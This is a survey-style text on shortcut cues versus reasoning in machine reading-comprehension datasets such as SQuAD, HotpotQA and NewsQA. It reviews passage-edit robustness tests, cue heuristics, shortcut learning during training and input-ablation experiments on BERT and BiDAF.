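# Surface Cues and Reasoning as Explanations of Differing Robustness Across Reading-Comprehension Datasets

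## Reading-comprehension tests, passage edits and the two explanations

Machine reading comprehension is a natural language processing task in which a computer program receives a passage and a question about it and has to produce the answer. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, trace the data-driven version of the task to a 1999 set of 600 reading questions for third to sixth graders. Most programs that take such tests now are language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text. A model that scores well on a dataset of passages and questions may score lower when someone edits the passages, and the size of the drop differs between datasets. A common explanation is that some datasets let a model answer from surface cues (features of wording, position or format that point to the answer without any understanding of the passage), while others require reasoning.

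In *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) postulate that a person or machine understands a passage if it can correctly answer arbitrary questions about it. They treat this ability as sufficient for understanding, but not necessary. Real datasets contain only a few kinds of question, so a high score on any of them is weaker evidence of understanding than the postulate requires. The main pitfall, according to Gardner and colleagues, is that a question can seem to need deep understanding but contain a cue that lets a model skip the intended reasoning. Relying on such cues to answer questions is called a shortcut.

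### Answer formats

The task consists of a passage, a question and an expected answer, each a sequence of words. In *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020) use one football report to show how the form of the answer can vary. The reader can answer "What was the final score of the game?" by copying 27-24 from the report. A copied stretch of text is called a span, and datasets built on spans are extractive. A question about how many points the winners won by requires the reader to work out the number 3 and write it freely. A multiple-choice question about who was injured comes with four players' names. Other datasets accept only yes or no, or ask for the missing words in a sentence.

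A test's format determines how well a program can score by guessing. With four options, random guessing scores 25%. On SQuAD's test set, Rajpurkar and colleagues got 1.3% exact matches by guessing randomly among candidate spans. Span answers are a little easier to guess than that figure suggests, since Gardner and colleagues regard span extraction as multiple choice with about a hundred options, and far fewer once a system can tell which spans are plausible.

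### Seven datasets

SQuAD 1.1, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, is the standard extractive dataset. It has more than 100,000 questions that paid online workers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", copied from a sentence about water vapour that falls under gravity.

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its paragraph, so a model can pick the span that seems most related to the question without checking that the text supports it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0 to remove that guarantee, adding 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer, each with a tempting wrong answer in the text. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it, and the question asks for the treaty's name. The tempting wrong answer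 is "Bald Eagle Protection Act", a different law.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of about 113,000 multi-hop questions, which are meant to require facts from two or more places, collected over pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. A typical question asks for the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album *Apple* came out. One paragraph identifies the singer Andrew Wood, and the other links him to the band Malfunkshun. The dataset marks the sentences that hold the evidence, called supporting sentences, and this question has five. In the usual setting, the model receives the two relevant paragraphs shuffled among eight irrelevant ones.

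*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents about 96,000 questions intended to require counting, sorting or arithmetic. To answer "Which kicker kicked the most field goals?", for example, a reader must find every field goal in a match report and count them by player. About two thirds of the answers are numbers.

*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) contains 16,000 yes/no questions that people had typed into Google without knowing the answer, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph. For example, "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?" is paired with a passage stating that the team reached the finals once and lost, so the answer is no. In the training data, 62% of answers are yes.

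*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains nearly 98,000 four-option questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. The options need not repeat the passage. In the paper's sample story, a girl hands a letter back to the postman and tells him she cannot afford the postage. The question is why she returned it. One option repeats her excuse, but the correct option is that she already knew the letter's message from signs her fiancé had put on the envelope.

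The commonsense dataset is CosmosQA, which has 35,588 four-option questions on blog posts about everyday life. A commonsense question requires everyday knowledge that the passage does not state. In *Cosmos QA*, Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) found that the passage does not state the correct answer to more than 83% of their questions. In one post, the writer clears old food out of the kitchen cupboards and mentions that a partner's parents keep dropping off boxes of groceries. The reader must infer that the writer needed the room. One of the older models tested in the study instead chose the option about a break-up with the partner, which shares the most words with the post.

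Extractive datasets and reasoning datasets overlap. Most HotpotQA answers are spans, as are all the answers in ReCoRD, a commonsense dataset that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) made from news articles by blanking out a name for the reader to restore from the passage. Format and required reasoning can vary separately, but SQuAD and CosmosQA differ in both.

### Scores and drops

For multiple-choice and yes/no questions the score is accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right. Copied spans need more care, because two people may mark slightly different stretches of text for the same answer. SQuAD has two measures, both of which ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives a point only if the model's answer equals one of the reference answers. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that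 occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough". Without "the", the reference has four words, including both of the model's, so precision is 2/2 = 1 and recall is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the scorer keeps the best result. The dataset's F1 is the average over questions.

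Other datasets adjust the scoring rules. DROP sets F1 to zero if the answer has a wrong number, even if other words match. In SQuAD 2.0, a model gets full marks on an unanswerable question if it abstains and zero if it answers. Chat models are harder to score with F1 because they tend to reply in sentences. "Gravity causes precipitation to fall" is right, but its F1 against "gravity" is only 0.33. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) therefore scores such models by inclusion match, which checks only whether the reply contains a reference answer. This measure is lenient, since a reply that gives both the right name and a wrong one also passes.

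Wu and colleagues compare scores before and after an edit using relative change, the difference divided by the original score. In one of their tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 93.16 to 85.9, a loss of 7.26 points and a relative drop of 7.79% (7.26 / 93.16). Relative change does not account for the score a model could get by guessing. A BoolQ model that falls from 80% to 71% loses about 11% of its score but half of its lead over a program that always outputs "yes", which scores about 62%. Retention above chance measures the second loss.

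### Four kinds of passage edit

A passage edit, which most papers call a perturbation, changes the text and leaves the question alone. Robustness is the share of its original score that a model keeps after a stated kind of edit. The stated kind matters, because edits differ in what they ought to do to the answer. Take this passage:

> The bridge at Carrow opened in 1871. Ellen Marsh designed it after Paul Reed turned the job down. It carried coal trains until the mine closed.

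The question is "Who designed the bridge at Carrow?" and the answer is Ellen Marsh.

| Edit | New text | Should a good reader's answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning | After Paul Reed turned the job down, Ellen Marsh designed it. | No |
| Changes the answer | Paul Reed designed it after Ellen Marsh turned the job down. | Yes, to Paul Reed |
| Adds a distractor | Hugo Lind designed the bridge at Farrow. (new last sentence) | No |
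| Destroys information | An engineer designed it after Paul Reed turned the job down. | Yes; the reader should decline to answer |

A distractor is text that resembles the evidence but does not answer the question. The best-known example, from Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), uses a question about which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph supports the answer John Elway. Jia and Liang appended a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a model that had answered correctly switched to Jeff Dean. They chose to add sentences rather than paraphrase existing ones partly because most small changes to a sentence alter its meaning. Such an edit is a fair test only if people still judge the expected answer correct, which Jia and Liang formally required.

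Passage edits also separate two faults. An oversensitive model changes its answer when the meaning has stayed the same, which edits that keep the meaning expose. An overstable model keeps its answer when a few changed words have altered the meaning. Edits that change the correct answer expose this fault, and so do distractors, because the model treats a sentence about something else as evidence. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) sorts the published methods by whether the edit changes the correct answer. This division is useful because a model that keeps its original answer is right only when the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged.

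Edits that change the right answer need a control. In *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) generated football reports in which a player "curled in" the goal from farthest away, then changed the text to "almost curled in", so that the right answer became another player. A model might fail on the altered version because its training included no questions comparing distances. They therefore made a control version that leaves out the altered sentence and has the same new answer, and counted only the cases where the model answered both the original and the control correctly. If the model then fails on the altered version, this suggests that it mishandled the word "almost".

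When an edit destroys information, the scoring has to change. A SQuAD 1.1 system must return a span whatever the passage says, and it can abstain only in a format like that of SQuAD 2.0. If the scorer keeps the original answer key, a high score after the edit suggests that the model did not need the removed information.

### What the two explanations predict

The usual account of uneven robustness combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that models stay accurate on a dataset when its questions offer cues and the edits leave those cues in place. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a SQuAD question about when hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail system. The passage contains only one date, November 2014, and the sentence with that date also shares the most words with the question.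 A program can therefore find the answer either by looking for a date or by matching words.

A simple program makes the prediction exact. From the sentences that name a person, it picks the one sharing the most words with the question and returns the first person named there. On the original Carrow passage it returns Ellen Marsh. It fails when the sentence is reordered to put Paul Reed first, even though the meaning is the same. Swapping the two names reverses the meaning, but the program still passes. It fails when the distractor is added, because the sentence about Hugo Lind repeats "designed the bridge at". When the designer's name is removed, it returns Paul Reed.

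Small variations reverse each of these results. If Marsh "drew up the plans for it" and the order stays the same, the program is still right. If she "nearly designed it, but Paul Reed took the job", it wrongly returns Marsh. A distractor about Ada Holt painting the station does not change the program's answer. If the first sentence is deleted, nothing connects Marsh with Carrow, but the program still returns her name, which counts as correct under the old answer key. The outcome depends on whether the edit changes the cue, which cannot be determined from the kind of edit alone. A model that relies on cues should therefore be highly robust to some edits and much less robust to others, even on the same dataset.

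The reasoning explanation predicts that robustness should fall as the number of facts a question requires rises, because an edit can interfere with any of them. Suppose an edit gives a model a 5% chance of misreading each supporting sentence, independently, and the model needs all of them. It keeps 95% of its correct answers when questions have one supporting sentence, about 90% with two, and 77% with five, as in the Malfunkshun question. Independence is a rough assumption, but the predicted direction does not depend on it. Edits outside the supporting sentences should have little effect, and in HotpotQA's ten-paragraph setting an edit to a randomly chosen paragraph misses the two relevant ones four times out of five. Removing a necessary fact should push the score down towards guessing.

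These predictions differ when a question that seems to need reasoning also contains a cue. Schlegel, Valentino and their co-authors found such a question in HotpotQA. It asks how many people lived in a certain city in 2010, and describes the city only by its distance and direction from Marietta Air Force Station. Answering it seems to take two steps, finding the city and then finding its population. But "2010" occurs in only one sentence of the supplied text, the one with the answer. A model that searches for "2010" should still answer correctly after any edit to the passage about the air force station, including its deletion, while a model that works through both steps should fail if the passage is deleted.

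A small drop can come from a model that read the edited passage properly or from one whose cue the edit happened to miss, so it does not by itself show understanding. Jia and Liang point out that a model that relies on superficial cues can do well on average as long as the cues are usually right. Even a good result on edits aimed at a cue is inconclusive. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro regard correct handling of their altered sentences as necessary but not sufficient for comprehension, because a model may have learned some other simple rule that their test does not cover. Large drops are ambiguous too, since a broken cue, a failed inference and an edit that made the question unanswerable all lower the score. To separate the explanations, an experimenter needs both edits that disturb the cue but keep the evidence, like the reordered Carrow sentence, and edits that remove evidence but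 keep the cue, like the deletion of the sentence before it.

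## Word-overlap and answer-type cues in SQuAD

The people who wrote SQuAD's questions had the passage in front of them. Rajpurkar and colleagues drew their articles from the 10,000 English Wikipedia pages that rank highest by PageRank, a measure based on links between pages, and split them into 23,215 paragraphs. Paid workers saw one paragraph at a time, had about four minutes to write up to five questions on it, and highlighted each answer in the text. They therefore already knew which sentence held the answer and could easily reuse its words in the question.

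Rajpurkar and colleagues tried to prevent this. They told workers to use their own words, repeated the reminder above every paragraph and disabled copy and paste. These precautions partly worked. Every question in a sample of 192 differed from its answer sentence in wording or grammar. But many questions stayed close to the text. In a geology example from Ho and colleagues, the question begins "Finding what helps to determine" and asks how to tell a normal fault from a thrust fault. A sentence in the passage begins "Finding the key bed" and continues in almost the same words as the question. The answer, "the key bed", appears where the question has "what".

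Rajpurkar and colleagues also built a fairly simple statistical model that scored candidate answers on features such as shared words and grammatical links. It picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time, but its answer exactly matched a reference answer for only about 40% of questions.

### Three cues in one question

The question "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?", from Sugawara and colleagues, has three cues that lead to the same answer. The first sentence of the passage, which comes from the article on the film *Spectre*, reports that hackers targeted Sony Pictures Entertainment in November 2014 and released confidential e-mails. The second sentence mentions memos about the film's production, and the third mentions a statement by Eon Productions.

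To pick the sentence by word overlap, Sugawara and colleagues strip words of their endings, ignore very common ones, and count how often the remaining question words appear in each sentence. The opening sentence contains "hackers", "Sony", "Pictures" and "e-mails". The quoted parts of the other two sentences contain none of the question's main words.

The question word then narrows the candidates by type, which here leaves only the date, November 2014. The neural model in the study gave that answer to the full question, and still gave it when the researchers deleted everything after "When".

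Position also helps narrow the search, since answers are in the first sentence more often than an even spread would produce. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, counted 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training answers there, or 32%. Paragraphs in the development set, the part of SQuAD that researchers use for testing, average about five sentences, so an even spread would put roughly 20% of answers in the first. Because about two-thirds of answers are in later sentences, position is useful mainly for choosing between candidates that the other cues have left.

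When several cues point to the same answer, a model can also use the remaining cues if an edit to the passage weakens one. Adding the film's release date at the end gives the passage two dates, but word overlap still favours the opening sentence. Moving the opening sentence to the end breaks only the position cue. Rewording "hackers" and "e-mails" weakens the overlap, but November 2014 is still the only date. A model that combined all three cues could answer correctly after any one of these edits without understanding what happened to Sony.

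### How much of SQuAD the cues cover

Sugawara and colleagues used BiDAF, a neural reading model that had held the best score on SQuAD, to measure how common such questions are. They applied two heuristics. In the first, they cut each question down to its first few words and counted how many answers BiDAF still found. In the second, they checked whether the answer lay in the sentence most similar to the question by the word count described above.

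BiDAF scored 77.2 F1 with full questions, 44.6 with only the first four words, 25.0 with the first two, and 14.9 with the first word alone. SQuAD questions average about twelve words, so about a third of the question was enough for 58% of the full score. But four words often reveal more than the answer type. For example, "When did hackers get" includes "hackers", which helps to find the sentence containing the answer. The one-word score measures the answer-type cue more cleanly, and it is low, evidently because most SQuAD passages contain several phrases of the right type.

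The overlap cue covers more questions. For 76.3% of questions, the answer was in the sentence most similar to the question, and BiDAF scored 80.6 F1 on these against 66.4 on the rest. When the researchers deleted all the other sentences, its score on the first group rose slightly to 82.8, so the rest of the passage did not help BiDAF answer those questions.

They ran the same tests on two other extractive datasets whose questions were collected differently. *NewsQA* (2016) introduced questions on CNN news stories as a harder alternative to SQuAD. Sen and Saffari (2020) explain in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* that NewsQA's question writers saw only a headline and a summary, and that other workers then looked for the answers in the full story. TriviaQA takes its questions from trivia enthusiasts, and its makers found documents to go with them afterwards.

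| BiDAF results | SQuAD | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the question writer saw | The passage | Headline and summary | No passage |
| Average sentences per passage | 5.2 | 30.3 | 28.5 |
| Average words per question | 11.8 | 8.0 | 19.0 |
| F1, full question | 77.2 | 56.4 | 49.3 |
| F1, first four words | 44.6 | 44.4 | 25.0 |
| F1, first word | 14.9 | 23.8 | 12.5 |
| Answer in most similar sentence | 76.3% | 46.3% | 20.5% |
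| F1 on those questions | 80.6 | 59.7 | 65.1 |
| F1 on the others | 66.4 | 53.5 | 45.2 |

Word overlap identifies the right sentence most often in SQuAD, whose question writers saw the passage, and least often in TriviaQA, whose question writers did not. Passage length contributes to this, because a thirty-sentence story has more sentences that could share words with the question by chance. The order differs for the answer-type cue, which helped most on NewsQA, supposedly the harder dataset. Given only the first word of the question, BiDAF kept 42% of its score on NewsQA, compared with 25% on TriviaQA and 19% on SQuAD. The gap between questions that overlap can solve and the others is largest in TriviaQA, at about 20 points, although this estimate rests on only 430 questions. Extractive datasets evidently differ a good deal in which cues they offer, and a dataset with a low overall score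 can still contain them.

### Simple systems and missing inputs

If systems answer SQuAD questions mostly from these cues, a system designed around them should do nearly as well as a complicated one. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) tested this in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*. They started from the rule that the answer should have the type the question asks for and appear near important question words. Their example asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage lists two palaces and the church, each followed by its dates in brackets. All three sets of dates fit the type, and the rule selects 1688–1692 because it is closest to the church's name.

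Their simplest system largely ignores word order. It considers every stretch of up to ten words as a possible answer and gives each one a total score:

score = type score + context score

The type score compares a question phrase such as "when" or "what year" with the candidate and the words around it. The context score depends on how many question words, or similar words, occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side of the candidate. Training sets the weights. This system reached 37.6 F1 on NewsQA and 56.2 on SQuAD's development set, where Rajpurkar and colleagues' model reached 51.0.

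A second system, FastQA, uses a recurrent neural network, which processes the passage word by word, in order. A plain version scored 58.2 F1. When Weissenborn and colleagues marked each passage word to show whether it also appears in the question, the score rose to 71.8. With a few more refinements, FastQA reached 77.1 on the test set, compared with 77.3 for BiDAF, which has an elaborate mechanism for comparing question and passage, and 77.9 for the best single model on the public ranking at the time. Knowing which passage words the question repeats therefore accounted for most of the gap between a weak system and a leading one. Matching words without regard to their order was not enough, however, since that approach scored only 56.2.

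Kaushik and Lipton (2018) judged SQuAD more favourably in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, concluding that it is unusually carefully designed. They withheld either the passage or the question from QANet, a model that scored 79.1 F1 with both. For the passage-only test, they paired each passage with a random question. For the question-only test, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. QANet scored 14.8 F1 from passages alone and 4.0 from questions alone. On Who-did-What, a dataset in which the reader restores a name missing from a news sentence, another model scored 52.2% from passages alone and 67.0% with both inputs.

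The two conclusions are compatible. A model can use word overlap only when it has both the question and the passage. Low scores on tests that remove one of them rule out cues contained in a single input, such as a name that is nearly always the answer. They don't show whether a model with both inputs does more than match words between them.

### Why training favours cues

A cue that works on most training questions quickly lowers a model's errors, so the model learns it. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied this process in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* using pairs of questions made from SQuAD. Each pair has an easy version that the model can answer using a cue and a hard version that requires it to recognise a paraphrase.

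In one set, the cue is the answer type. The researchers reworded each question by machine-translating it from English through German and Chinese and back. One reworded question asks who "was named the most influential music girl". The passage says that Forbes rated Beyoncé the most powerful female musician, then mentions an album with Lisa. The hard version keeps both names, so the model has to connect "most influential music girl" with "most powerful female musician". The easy version omits the sentence about Lisa, so Beyoncé is the only person left. In a second set, the cue is word overlap. The hard passages contain only a reworded answer sentence, while the easy ones also contain the original wording.

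Lai and colleagues then trained models on mixtures with between 0% and 90% easy questions. On the answer-type set, BiDAF scored 69% F1 on hard questions after training on only hard questions, and 55% after training on a mixture with 90% easy questions. Its score on easy questions changed much less. One test question asks when Luther graduated, and the passage gives the years he entered university and received his master's degree. When trained on hard questions, BiDAF linked "graduate" to the degree. Once easy questions made up more than 70% of the training data, it matched only the answer type and got the question wrong.

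The cues were also quicker to learn. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, needed 250 training steps to reach 90% F1 on the easy answer-type questions and 350 on the hard ones. The easy questions also required less capacity. When only part of its final layer was active, BERT could reach 91% on easy questions with 96 units but needed 384 for hard ones.

Lai and colleagues suggest that the learning order explains the effect of the mixture. Training changes a model in small steps that reduce its average error. If a cue is enough to answer 90% of questions, the model learns it early, which removes most of the error. The remaining tenth of questions is too small to make it learn a harder method. The training curves fit this account. When 90% of the training questions were easy, BiDAF's score on hard questions stayed roughly flat after the first 300 steps, but when only 10% were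 easy, it kept rising, to above 60%. The explanation is still partly conjecture, and the labels are imperfect. In a manual check, 30 of 36 answerable hard questions needed the paraphrase. Easy passages in the answer-type set are also shorter, which would help any reader, but that cannot explain the fall from 69% to 55%, because the hard test questions were the same throughout.

Ko and colleagues trained BERT only on the SQuAD questions whose answers lie in the first sentence, so position was always a reliable cue during training. This model scored 37.48 F1 on the ordinary development set, while BERT trained on an equal number of randomly chosen questions scored 85.06. The biased model scored 85.81 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.12 when it was anywhere else.

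Ko and colleagues got much better results from the same training questions by changing how they trained BERT. During training, they combined its predictions with a fixed score that favoured the first sentence, and the model learned how much weight to give that score. Because the score already supplied the position cue, BERT could gain little by learning the cue itself. They removed the score at test time, and BERT reached 81.64 F1. The training data therefore contained the evidence BERT needed to learn to read the rest of the passage, but ordinary training had not led it to use that evidence.

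Some cues are harder to remove through training than others. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, trained models on questions that could be answered using any of three cues: answer position, word matching or type matching. They then tested the models on questions where only one cue worked, or none did. The models did best where only position worked, but word matching and type matching alone also gave better results than no cue, so the models had learned a mixture of the three.

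Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of training questions on which a given cue fails. When the position cue failed on 70% of them, BERT scored equally well on questions where the cue works and questions where it fails. For word and type matching, a gap remained at almost every proportion. In ordinary SQuAD, the position cue fails on about 68% of training questions, close to the 70% at which the scores were equal. Word matching succeeds on most questions, and the researchers found that changing the proportion alone was not enough to remove BERT's reliance on it.

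### Whether a model uses an available cue

A model does not necessarily rely on a cue that is sufficient to answer a question. With only the word "When" as its question, BiDAF had just the answer type to use, so its success there does not show how it handles the full question. Weissenborn and colleagues checked 50 of FastQA's correct answers and found that 44 fitted their rule. But a careful reader's answers would usually also be of the right type and near the question's words.

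Answer position is the clearest case of a cue that a model did not rely on. Ko and colleagues also trained BERT on all of SQuAD. It scored 88.68 F1 when the answer was in the first sentence and 88.61 when it was not, even though more answers appear in the first sentence than in any other.

BiDAF's results also rule out the simplest word-overlap explanation, that the model always answers from the sentence most similar to the question. Such a model would score close to zero when the answer was in another sentence, but BiDAF scored 66.4. Sugawara and colleagues then isolated the questions that neither heuristic could answer, where using only two question words earned no credit and the answer was outside the most similar sentence. BiDAF scored 45.2 F1 on these questions, which made up 15.7% of SQuAD. That is far below its average but well above what guessing would produce.

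Part of any such gap may arise because some questions are harder for everyone. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that people scored 93.9 F1 when the answer was a date and 82.4 when it was a verb phrase. Their statistical model scored 72.1 and 31.2, a much wider gap. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) turn this comparison into a method. They split a test set by one cue, such as how many words separate the answer from the nearest question word, and score the model on both parts. They use repeated random samples to estimate how much of the difference could be due to chance. They then calculate the same difference for SQuAD's human annotators and count a gap against the model only if it is larger than the human one.

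Errors are better evidence that a model uses a cue than correct answers are, because in an error the cue and a proper reading give different answers. Weissenborn and colleagues traced about 35 of 55 FastQA mistakes to simply applying their rule. For example, when asked for the date of Fresno's record low temperature, FastQA gave the date of the record high, which the passage mentions first. Both dates fit the rule because they have the right type and are near the question's words, so only the structure of the sentence separates them.

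Sen and Saffari found a similar pattern in questions that have no answer in the passage. They trained a separate BERT model on each of five datasets. When a question shared many words with its passage, more of the models answered correctly if the passage contained the answer, but fewer recognised when it did not. High overlap seems to have led the models to answer whether or not the passage supported an answer, a weakness that added distractor sentences also exploit.

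The models in these experiments date from 2022 or earlier, and most were trained on SQuAD. Current language models that answer from a prompt are trained differently, so these results don't show whether they follow the same cues. A model may follow these cues even without training on SQuAD, since Mikula and colleagues found that models trained on other question-answering datasets often relied on the same cues to a comparable degree.

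## Removing information to see what a dataset requires

Knowing that one model relies on a cue does not settle what the dataset demands, since another model might answer the same questions by careful reading. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, tested datasets more directly. They deleted or scrambled whatever part of the text a given reading skill depends on, then checked whether a model could still answer. This is input ablation, and it follows a simple rule. Let x be a question with its passage, y the correct answer and f a model, so that f(x) is the model's answer. For a skill s, the researcher picks an edit σ that removes the features the skill needs. Then:

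if f(x) = y and f(σ(x)) = y, then x is solvable without s

Suppose σ deletes function words such as "the", "it" and "after". The Carrow passage reads roughly "bridge Carrow opened 1871. Ellen Marsh designed Paul Reed turned job." If a model still names Ellen Marsh as the designer, answering the question did not require the grammatical information in those words.

One model that answers a question without a skill is enough to show that the question does not require it, because a required skill is one that every possible reader needs. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the skill is required. If f(σ(x)) is wrong, this model could not answer without the missing features, but a different model might. The model may also have failed because the edited text was strange, or because the edit removed more than intended.

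In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed an extreme case using natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They added one code word to each sentence so that the pair of code words determined the label, but neither word did so alone. A model given only one of the sentences can do no better than guess, which makes the dataset look demanding. Yet a model given both can find the label by memorising nine pairs of code words, without understanding any English.

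They found a milder version in SNLI, a real inference dataset. A BERT-based model scored 70.1% when given only the second sentence and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the first. Given the noun "camera", for example, it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in the training data tend to smile.

Success on partial input, such as BiDAF's on one-word questions, is also limited evidence because it does not show how a model handles the full text. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports that inference models given both sentences mostly succeeded on edited examples that models given only one were bound to fail. A correct answer after an ablation can also be luck. When Sugawara and colleagues deleted every question in SQuAD 2.0, BERT still scored 50.1 F1, because it abstained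 each time and about half the questions have no answer.

### Twelve ablations on SQuAD and HotpotQA

Sugawara and colleagues chose twelve skills, six for reading and six for reasoning, and ran an ablation for each skill on ten datasets. They trained BERT-large, the larger of the two original BERT models, on each dataset's ordinary text and edited only the test questions. The exception was the ablation that anonymised the vocabulary, for which they also edited the training text.

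| What BERT receives | Skill under test | SQuAD 1.1: F1 (relative change) | HotpotQA: F1 (relative change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | – | 91.5 | 63.6 |
| Only the question word ("who", "when") from the question | Reading the rest of the question | 15.2 (−83.4%) | 15.0 (−76.4%) |
| Function words only | Recognising content words | 17.4 (−81.0%) | 7.8 (−87.8%) |
| Content words only | Recognising function words | 80.7 (−11.8%) | 56.2 (−11.6%) |
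| Anonymised vocabulary | Knowing what words mean | 61.2 (−33.1%) | 16.8 (−73.6%) |
| Most similar sentence only | Reading the whole passage | 68.5 (−25.1%) | 16.9 (−73.4%) |
| Words shuffled across the passage | Recognising word order | 35.9 (−60.7%) | 23.6 (−62.9%) |
| Words shuffled inside each sentence | Combining words into sentence meanings | 62.1 (−32.1%) | 43.1 (−32.2%) |
| Sentence order shuffled | Following links between sentences | 90.3 (−1.3%) | 53.7 (−15.6%) |
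| Random numbers in place of real ones | Arithmetic | 89.5 (−2.2%) | 60.0 (−5.6%) |
| Logical words dropped ("not", "every") | Explicit logic | 91.0 (−0.5%) | 62.1 (−2.3%) |
| Pronouns dropped | Working out what pronouns refer to | 91.2 (−0.2%) | 63.4 (−0.3%) |
| Causal words dropped ("because") | Explicit cause and effect | 91.2 (−0.3%) | 63.3 (−0.5%) |

Removing function words lowers BERT's performance by almost exactly the same share on both datasets, whereas one would expect a larger drop on HotpotQA if it required more reasoning about how words relate. The removed words make up about a third of the text in each dataset, yet BERT still answers most of the questions it could answer before. Shuffling the words within each sentence also lowers performance by 32% on both datasets.

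The gap appears with anonymisation, which replaces each word in the passage and question with its part of speech and a number. The same word always gets the same number within a passage. One SQuAD question asks to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared in Lourdes in 1858. The passage's "Virgin Mary reputedly appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous" becomes "noun7 noun8 adv3 verb4 prep4 noun27 noun28 noun29". The edited question also contains noun7, noun8, verb4 and prep4, and BERT correctly picked the three nouns that follow them in the passage. It could have done this by matching repeated symbols, without using the words' meanings.

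This was enough for BERT to score 61.2 F1 on SQuAD, with a vocabulary of only 248 symbols. It scored 16.8 on HotpotQA. Even that overstates its performance, because BERT scored 10.0 on HotpotQA and 12.0 on SQuAD without any question. If we treat those no-question scores as guessing, BERT kept about 62% of its lead over guessing on SQuAD and 13% on HotpotQA.

Keeping only the sentence most similar to the question produces a gap of about the same size. Sugawara and colleagues attribute HotpotQA's loss to its need for evidence from several sentences. That is plausible, but they infer it from a failure that could have other causes. The edit deletes 94% of the average passage in HotpotQA, compared with 71% in SQuAD, and no reader could recover the answer if word overlap selects a sentence that doesn't contain it.

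Most of the edits in the last four rows change little of the text, so the results are only limited evidence that neither dataset tests logic, pronouns or causes. The logical-words edit removes two of the roughly 148 words and punctuation marks in an average SQuAD passage. About a quarter of SQuAD's questions have passages with no logical words, and a third have passages with no causal words, so the corresponding edit leaves those passages unchanged. These questions are solvable without such words, but only because the passages never contained any. The edits also don't remove implicit reasoning, since a passage can describe a cause without using "because".

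### Shorter passages and retraining

Most of the anonymisation gap depends on HotpotQA's eight irrelevant paragraphs. When Sugawara and colleagues removed them, BERT scored 76.3 F1 on the ordinary text and 56.4 on the anonymised text, a loss of 26.1%, compared with 33.1% on SQuAD. HotpotQA's questions are therefore no harder than SQuAD's to answer by matching symbols when a model is given only the two relevant paragraphs, but they become harder when it has to match across all ten.

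Sugawara and colleagues infer that long distracting documents push models to go beyond matching word patterns, but some of HotpotQA's fragility could come from BERT's input limit rather than the questions. HotpotQA passages average 1,206 words and punctuation marks, about eight times as many as SQuAD's, and BERT could take in at most 512 word pieces at a time. It therefore processed each passage in overlapping windows, and the two relevant paragraphs may not have fallen in the same window.

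The same doubt applies to sentence order. Shuffling rearranges five or six sentences on one topic in a SQuAD passage, but nearly fifty sentences from ten articles in a HotpotQA passage. In HotpotQA, "he" may therefore end up after a sentence about a different man, and two supporting sentences that were in the same BERT input window may be separated. Sugawara and colleagues report the control without distractors only for anonymisation, so it is unclear how much of the 15.6% loss would remain if the distractors were removed.

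A model that has trained only on grammatical English may do poorly on shuffled sentences even if they contain all the information it needs. To separate the effect of unfamiliar text from that of missing information, Sugawara and colleagues repeated three ablations with a BERT model that had also trained on the edited text.

| Relative change from the original score | SQuAD 1.1, ordinary training | SQuAD 1.1, retrained | HotpotQA, ordinary training | HotpotQA, retrained |
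|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words only | −11.8% | −6.6% | −11.6% | −3.0% |
| Words shuffled inside each sentence | −32.1% | −9.9% | −32.2% | +5.0% |
| Words shuffled across the passage | −60.7% | −25.7% | −62.9% | −27.4% |

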